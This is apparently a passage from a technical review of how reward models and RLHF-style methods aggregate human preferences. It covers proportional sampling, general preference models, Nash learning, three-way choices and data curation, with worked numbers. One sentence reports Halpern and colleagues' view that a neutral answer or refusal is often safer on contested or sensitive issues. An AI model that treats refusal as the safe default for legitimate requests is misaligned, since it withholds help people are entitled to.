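Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a different way to represent disagreement. They want a language model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise votes don't reveal these shares, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every alternative, so the share of such people can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate, u. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit:

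$$\pi(i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i=\min_{j\ne i}\,p(i,j)$$

For Bradley-Terry weights of 4, 2 and 1, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/5, which add up to 1.2. The language model would then give the three answers 56%, 28% and 17% of the time. The true shares of first choices could be 57%, 29% and 14% if everyone draws rankings from the top down with these weights. They could also be 67%, 13% and 20%, as in the earlier crowd of error-free raters with the same pooled rates. In either case, every answer gets at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of its proportional share.

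This method assumes that the raters have rankings, so it makes sense only for rates inside the polytope. If the rates around a cycle are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, each limit is 0.1. At most 30% of the raters could then have a first choice, but every rater with a ranking has one. The formula scales the three limits up to one third each, which hides the contradiction. For a majority cycle of three answers, the limits add up to 3 minus the triangle sum, so they total less than 1 exactly when the triangle sum exceeds 2.

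Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, from which they sampled 100,000 pairwise comparisons. Because the comparisons came from complete rankings, the true rates had to lie inside the polytope. The researchers measured how often people would prefer the recommended movie to a random one, and the lowest ratio of a movie's recommendation rate to its share of first choices:

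| Method | Win rate against a random movie | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 60% | 0.49 |
| Proportional method, shifted fully toward popular movies | 78% | 0 |

A setting in the method controls the shift in the last row, so a developer can also choose values in between.

The tests with a language model used simulated or artificial raters. With 1,000 simulated people who ranked ten colors, the proportional method had a lowest ratio of 0.09 and a win rate of 62%, compared with 0 and 86% for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the votes without a separate reward model. The differences were smaller when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for general instructions. For groups that prefer different styles, for example, the proportional method raised the lowest ratio from 0.38 to 0.50 and hardly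 changed the win rate.

### Models that predict each pair

A pair model reads two answers and predicts how often raters prefer the first. Comparing K answers in this way takes on the order of K² runs. The general preference model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, needs only K runs because it processes each answer separately and turns it into a list of numbers. With two numbers per answer, x and y, the prediction is

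$$\log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(j,i)} = x_i\,y_j - y_i\,x_j$$

Swapping i and j reverses the sign. If y is 1 for every answer, the right side is x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If three answers instead lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.894, each step around the circle has log-odds of ln 2, which reproduces Condorcet's rates. With enough numbers per answer, the model can fit any rates strictly between 0 and 1, inside or outside the polytope.

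Because of this flexibility, a good fit doesn't show why a cycle exists. The model fits a cycle caused by biased assignment just as well as one caused by cyclic raters. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on this model by splitting preferences explicitly into a transitive part and a cyclic part, but even this split doesn't reveal whether the raters are transitive. For example, the log-odds for Condorcet's groups would be entirely cyclic, although every rater has a ranking.

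Zhang and colleagues built four data sets with cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI ratings of language-model answers. In one, honesty takes priority over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got 50% to 63%. A Bradley-Terry model produces a single ranking, which can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. The experiment shows that their model can learn cycles when they exist, but these cycles don't come from human votes.

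On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, the general preference model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. These are its best results among the four sizes tested for the list of numbers. Cycles are an unlikely reason for the gains, because each RewardBench item is a choice between two answers, and a single pair can't form a cycle. The extra numbers may have made the preferences easier to learn.

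The researchers also used both kinds of model to train language models and had GPT-4-turbo judge the results. Training with the general preference model gave a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, but it also produced longer answers. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. These results give little reason to expect that people would prefer its answers.

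### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer with a pair model still has to decide which answers the language model should give. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, treats the choice as a game between two language models. Each tries to produce answers that raters prefer to the other's:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\pi,\;j\sim\pi'}\big[p(i,j)\big]$$

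Here π and π′ are the two models' probabilities of giving each answer. Practical versions also penalize moving too far from the original language model. Liu and colleagues prove that without this penalty, if one answer beats each of the others by a majority, the solution always gives that answer. This holds even if the majorities are only 51% or the other answers form a cycle.

If no answer beats all the others and there are no ties, the solution mixes at least three answers. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the distance between 1/2 and the rate at which raters prefer one of the other two answers to the other. For Condorcet's groups, each answer therefore has a probability of 1/3. If answer 1 beats answer 2 at a rate of 0.65, answer 2 beats answer 3 at 0.65, and answer 3 beats answer 1 at 0.9, the distances are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.4. The language model then gives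 answer 2 about 57% of the time and the other two about 21% each.

Nash learning handles both sets of rates in the same way, although Condorcet's lie inside the polytope and the second set lies outside. A developer who has chosen Nash learning can therefore use it without knowing the test result, as long as the rates are trustworthy.

### The same votes, different answers

These methods can recommend different answers even when only one mix of rankings fits the pooled rates. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. The rates are p(A,B) = 0.6, p(B,C) = 1 and p(A,C) = 0.6. The triangle sum is 2, so the rates pass the test, and no other mix of rankings fits them.

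| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward, fully optimized | Always B |
| Nash learning | Always A |
| Proportional method | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Calibrated ensemble | One reward function that favors A, with weight 60%, and one that favors B, with weight 40% |

With equally many votes on each pair, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their total wins. B wins every vote against C and 40% of votes against A, so its win rates add up to 1.4, while A's two rates of 0.6 add up to 1.2. The fitted scores predict that B beats A in 58% of votes, although the actual rate is 40%. The polytope test can't settle whether B should win because it has broader support or A should win because a majority puts it first, since that is a question of values.

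Vote counts also don't measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider two answers, of which 70% of users slightly prefer the first and the rest strongly prefer the second. If the first answer is worth 1 unit more than the second to each person in the majority and 10 units less to everyone else, its average advantage is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the population as a whole is better off with the second. But under the Bradley-Terry model of each user, the first wins about 51% of the votes and gets the higher score. With only two answers, any win rate lies in the polytope, so the test cannot flag this case.

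Aouad and colleagues suggest keeping a single reward but training it to predict as many individual votes as possible, instead of fitting the rates. With simulated personas calibrated to real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method relies on tastes varying symmetrically around the average. Tastes aren't symmetric in the 70–30 example, and the method would still choose the majority's answer.

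For some prompts, representing the raters in any way may be inappropriate. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues. On questions of fact, a developer will usually want the correct answer even if 40% of raters prefer another.

### What a choice among three answers adds

A designer who wants to serve different groups differently needs to know what those groups are, and pairwise votes from unidentified raters don't show this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, a broad class of standard estimators can't reliably recover even how much preferences vary between people.

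Asking raters to pick the best of three answers instead of two can reveal disagreement that pairwise votes hide, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose answers differ only in length, and half the raters like long answers as much as the other half like short ones. The votes on every pair then split evenly, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when the choice is between a short, a medium and a long answer, raters who don't care about length pick each a third of the time, while the divided raters seldom pick the medium one. If each step in length changes a rater's log-odds by 3, the medium answer gets only about 5% of the divided raters' votes.

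More generally, they show that one choice among three answers per person is enough to identify the distribution of preferences, given enough people. The result assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer plus the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry model. The answers must also vary enough in these features, and which answers a person sees must not depend on that person's preferences. Many varied pairs from each person would also work, but more complex rewards require more pairs.

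For three answers and raters who follow rankings, choices among three help even without these assumptions. Let f₁ be the share of people who pick answer 1 as the best of three. Answer 1 ranks above answer 2 if it is at the top or if the ranking is 3-1-2, so the weight of that ranking is

$$w(3\text{-}1\text{-}2)=p(1,2)-f_1$$

The weights of the other five rankings can be calculated in the same way. If any weight is clearly negative, no mix of rankings fits both kinds of data, even if the pairwise data pass the test on their own. Adding a best-of-three question therefore makes the test stricter and more informative.

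With four answers, raters' choices from every possible menu don't always identify the mix of rankings behind them. An even split between the rankings 1-2-3-4 and 2-1-4-3 produces the same choice frequencies as an even split between 1-2-4-3 and 2-1-3-4. Complete rankings would distinguish the two groups, but raters can't express a cycle in a ranking. A developer who wants to distinguish such groups and also detect cycles needs some separate pairwise judgments as well as rankings.

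Chidambaram and colleagues tested the advantage of three-way choices on simulated raters with three types of personality, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. They then estimated each rater's type and trained a separate language model for each type. For the two opposite types, accuracy was 58% with three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% with pairs. For the third type, pairs did slightly better, at 65% compared with 63%. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with human raters.

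*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) recommends repeating questions and letting raters abstain. This could separate lasting differences between raters from votes by raters who had no clear preference but were forced to choose.

### When the test is worth running

The main argument for the test is that disagreement and cycles call for different remedies. If raters disagree but each has a stable ranking, a developer can train several reward functions or let users choose between them. If raters make more mistakes on certain pairs, clearer instructions or more careful judgments would help, while an ensemble of reward functions would preserve some of the mistakes. If many raters truly have cyclic preferences, no set of reward functions can represent them, and a pair model becomes more attractive. If the data fail the test, the developer at least learns that disagreement alone does not explain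 them.

A pass gives much less guidance, because it does not rule out any of these three explanations. Developers choosing between the remedies would learn more by asking the same people again than by collecting more single votes.

There is also little sign that cycles are the main limit on current reward models. Bakshi and colleagues found that models that allowed cycles barely improved predictions on Chatbot Arena. A reward model's harder task is to predict preferences between new answers to new prompts, and even perfect knowledge of the rates for three answers to one prompt would help little with that.

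Better labels have so far brought clearer gains. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Human annotators verified a small part of the data using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled more pairs by following the human examples, and reward models helped decide which of the remaining labels to keep. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, outscored all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Other teams had changed the loss function of an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, but none of their versions beat the original on average.

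This kind of curation effectively treats cycles as noise. If three labels form a cycle, any set of scores contradicts at least one of them, so a filter based on a reward model's scores tends to send that label back for checking or drop it. That is sensible if the label was a mistake, but if the cycle came from people with different rankings, the filter removes someone's actual preference. Benchmarks that count one answer in each pair as correct can't reveal this loss.

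Before filtering, a developer could run the test on a few dozen prompts, with many raters on each pair and some repeated questions. This would cost little compared with 26 million labels. If the data clearly fail, the developer has reason to check how raters were assigned and inspect the difficult pairs before switching to a more flexible model. If the data pass and raters still disagree in the same way when questions are repeated, the developer should look closely at whose votes the filter would remove.
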